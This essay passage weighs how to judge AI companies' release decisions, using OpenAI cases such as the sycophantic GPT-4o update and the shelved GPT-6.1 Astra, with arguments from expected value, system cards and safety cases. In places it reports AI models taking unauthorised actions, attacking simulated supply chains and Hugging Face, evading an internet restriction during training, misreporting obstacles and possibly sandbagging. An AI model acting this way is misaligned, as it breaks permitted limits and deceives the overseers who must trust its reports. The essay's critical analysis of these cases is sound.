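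Passing a safety test can show little about how a model behaves in other situations, as the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, illustrates. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations.

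Withholding the model also sacrificed fairly little. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could train the new model further, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says it planned to do. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers went without the improvements for roughly seven weeks. If having the improvements for those weeks was worth 5 units and a serious incident would have done 500 units of harm, withholding the model was sound at any risk of such an incident above 1%, provided that the extra training removed the danger.

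Neither Rai nor Mint gives a figure for Jain's "bar", so their reports don't show whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI lowered it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This may be a milder fault than the ones that stopped GPT-6.1.

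If GPT-6.2 Astra causes no trouble, that will not show that GPT-6.1 would have been harmless, because OpenAI trained the later model further and may have given it different safeguards. A simulation would be more informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes one that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. If a withheld model took unauthorised actions in 27 of 54,000 tasks, or one in 2,000, and customers would have given it ten million tasks a week, the company could estimate that it had avoided about 5,000 unauthorised actions a week. Reviewers would still have to guess how many of those would have done any damage.

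### "Our earlier releases went well"

Companies can defend a release by pointing out that previous ones caused no disaster. But after 20 releases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is still about 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The defence also depends on the new model resembling the old ones. In its 2025 post on safety, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems.

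OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive systems and learning from their use, offers a better version of the defence. On this view, a release is justified partly by what it will teach the company about the next one. This prospective argument can be a good one. For example, OpenAI learned from two days of real use that the GPT-4o update was a mistake, which weeks of testing might have missed.

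However, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models very often with only minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. The argument also requires that the company be able to undo the release. OpenAI could switch ChatGPT back to the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not have withdrawn GPT-2 from people who had copied it.

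Gradual release requires waiting to learn from each model. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* argues that a company serious about it would release a new model only after society had adapted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. That standard may be too strict, since society might never fully adapt to anything. But if some harms take a year to appear, a company that releases a model every month will have a full year's record for only the first model when it launches the thirteenth.

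### "Our users are happy"

A popular product has presumably done its users some good, so revenue is relevant to whether a release turned out well. It shows that the decision was sound only if the users' approval meets the conditions for later endorsement discussed earlier. Approval of GPT-4o fails the most basic of them, because the April update's fault was that it pleased people too readily, and their approval was partly a result of that fault.

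People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers. Their attachment was a reason to consider these users before withdrawing the model, but it could not have been a reason to release it, just as a mother's love for her child was not a reason to conceive at fourteen.

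Customers' approval also doesn't account for the risk to other people. Suppose 100 million users each gain 5 units of value from a model that has a 1% chance of doing 60 billion units of damage to people who don't use it. The users gain 500 million units in total, but the expected damage is 600 million. The release was therefore unsound, even in the 99 cases out of 100 where the damage never happens and every user is glad to have the model.

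Investors' approval has the same limitation. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after a series of security incidents. This suggests that investors expected large profits despite the incidents. It is little evidence of the risks to other people, except to the extent that investors expected OpenAI to have to pay for any harm.

### "We have apologised and changed our practice"

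After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Nearly 17 months later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorised actions. That is decent evidence that OpenAI took the promise seriously, and a reason to trust the company a little more in future, but it doesn't make the April 2025 decision any better.

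An organisation's later conduct is better evidence of reform than its announcements. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI detected the problem quickly but had not prevented it. It then paused work on its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

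Apologies often concern what a company did *after* something went wrong. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. In October 2026, OpenAI admitted in Australia that its response to a breach was "not good enough". Taken literally, this admission is about the response and leaves open whether the company should have run the model with the access and safeguards it had.

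Deploying a system and responding to the problems it causes are separate decisions, which different people may have made at different times with different evidence. One can be good even if the other is bad. By OpenAI's own account, launching the GPT-4o update was the wrong call, but the company noticed the problem within days, softened it with new instructions to the model on the Sunday night, and began a full withdrawal on the Monday. A company might also take a sensible risk and then handle the consequences badly.

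A company's response to a breach is relevant to its earlier decision in one important way, because it affects how much harm the breach will do. Suppose an experiment is worth 2 and has a 2% chance of causing a breach. If the company would contain the breach and warn the victims within a day, the loss would be 50, and the expected loss is 1. If it would take a month, the loss would be 200, and the expected loss is 4. The experiment is therefore sound for a company with a good plan for breaches, but unsound for one that should have known it had none. A reviewer would need to check whether anyone had written or rehearsed such a plan before the experiment began. An admission that the response was poor is a good reason to ask for evidence of a plan, but it cannot replace that evidence.

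### Records made before release

Reviewers can judge a past release fairly if the company wrote down its reasons before the result was known. The simplest such record is a dated estimate of the risk, which guards against hindsight bias. A series of these estimates can also show whether the company estimates risks well, though a single estimate shows little. If a company puts the risk of a serious fault at 1% for each of 200 launches, it should expect about two such faults. Ten would be very strong evidence that its estimates were too low.

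System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's capabilities and safety tests, now contain some material of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes a forecast, based on simulated deployment, of how the model will misbehave. Anyone with data on the model's later behaviour could compare it with the forecast. The card also covers outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which are useful because a company has an interest in how its own tests turn out.

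Thresholds help if the company sets them before it sees the results. OpenAI publishes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement and the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it says it applied stronger safeguards as a result. A numerical threshold would also help for behaviour such as honesty. For example, a company could commit to releasing a model only if the model misreports its actions in fewer than one task in 1,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 test tasks without a failure to be reasonably confident that the model meets this threshold.

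A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to state its assumptions, so a reviewer can later see which one failed and whether anyone had reason to doubt it. A safety case for the GPT-4o update would have had to include something like "users will give low ratings to harmful behaviour", and a colleague might well have challenged that. The GPT-6 Astra card contains parts of such a case. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in the card that it relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment, with monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an extra layer of protection. OpenAI added that it would probably be unable to catch a model that was covertly sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). If it does miss such a model, reviewers won't be able to say that it overlooked the risk, but they may ask why it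 deployed the model anyway.

Companies also need to record dissent for every launch. Suppose testers object to 20 launches out of 100, and three of those go wrong, compared with two of the other 80. The failure rate is then 15% for launches that drew objections and 2.5% for the rest, so managers should take objections seriously. Someone who looked only at the five failures would learn that testers had objected to three of them, but not whether testers objected to most launches anyway, in which case the objections would be weak evidence of risk.

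The public usually hears about dissent by accident or after the event. OpenAI described its testers' unease about a GPT-4o update only after withdrawing it, and Brundage made his criticisms after he had left. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying around the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he was "very worried" that the model was sandbagging on safety work it disliked. An objection recorded at the time is valuable even if he turns out to be wrong, because it shows what a well-placed employee could reasonably suspect then.

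### How much companies publish

Companies used to publish system cards and test results less consistently. *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), an April press report, describes how OpenAI launched its deep research model weeks before publishing the system card. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released one version of a model but published test results for another. Google had been slow to publish some reports, and other companies left out the usual detail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that no law required such reports. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

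A card that comes out weeks late is much less useful for judging the decision, because the authors may already know how the launch went. Later edits cause a similar problem. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI changed the wording of the GPT-6.2 card's self-improvement section on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which is the right remedy if it lists every substantive change.

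A larger gap concerns the models that companies don't release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The recent updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include that card but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies understandably write system cards for products, since customers don't need one for a model they can't use. As a result, outsiders can examine a company's reasons for releasing a model far more easily than its reasons for withholding one, even though a withheld model gives them no outcome to learn from. A short report on each shelved model, with its test results and the threshold it missed, would let people check whether the company had been prudent, overcautious or merely late.

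Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, and employees may object less freely if they expect their words to be published. An outside auditor or a regulator could hold the complete file instead. Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. Even without an auditor, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its file on the day of release, which is a short code computed from the contents that reveals nothing about them. The company could use it years later to prove that it had not altered the file.
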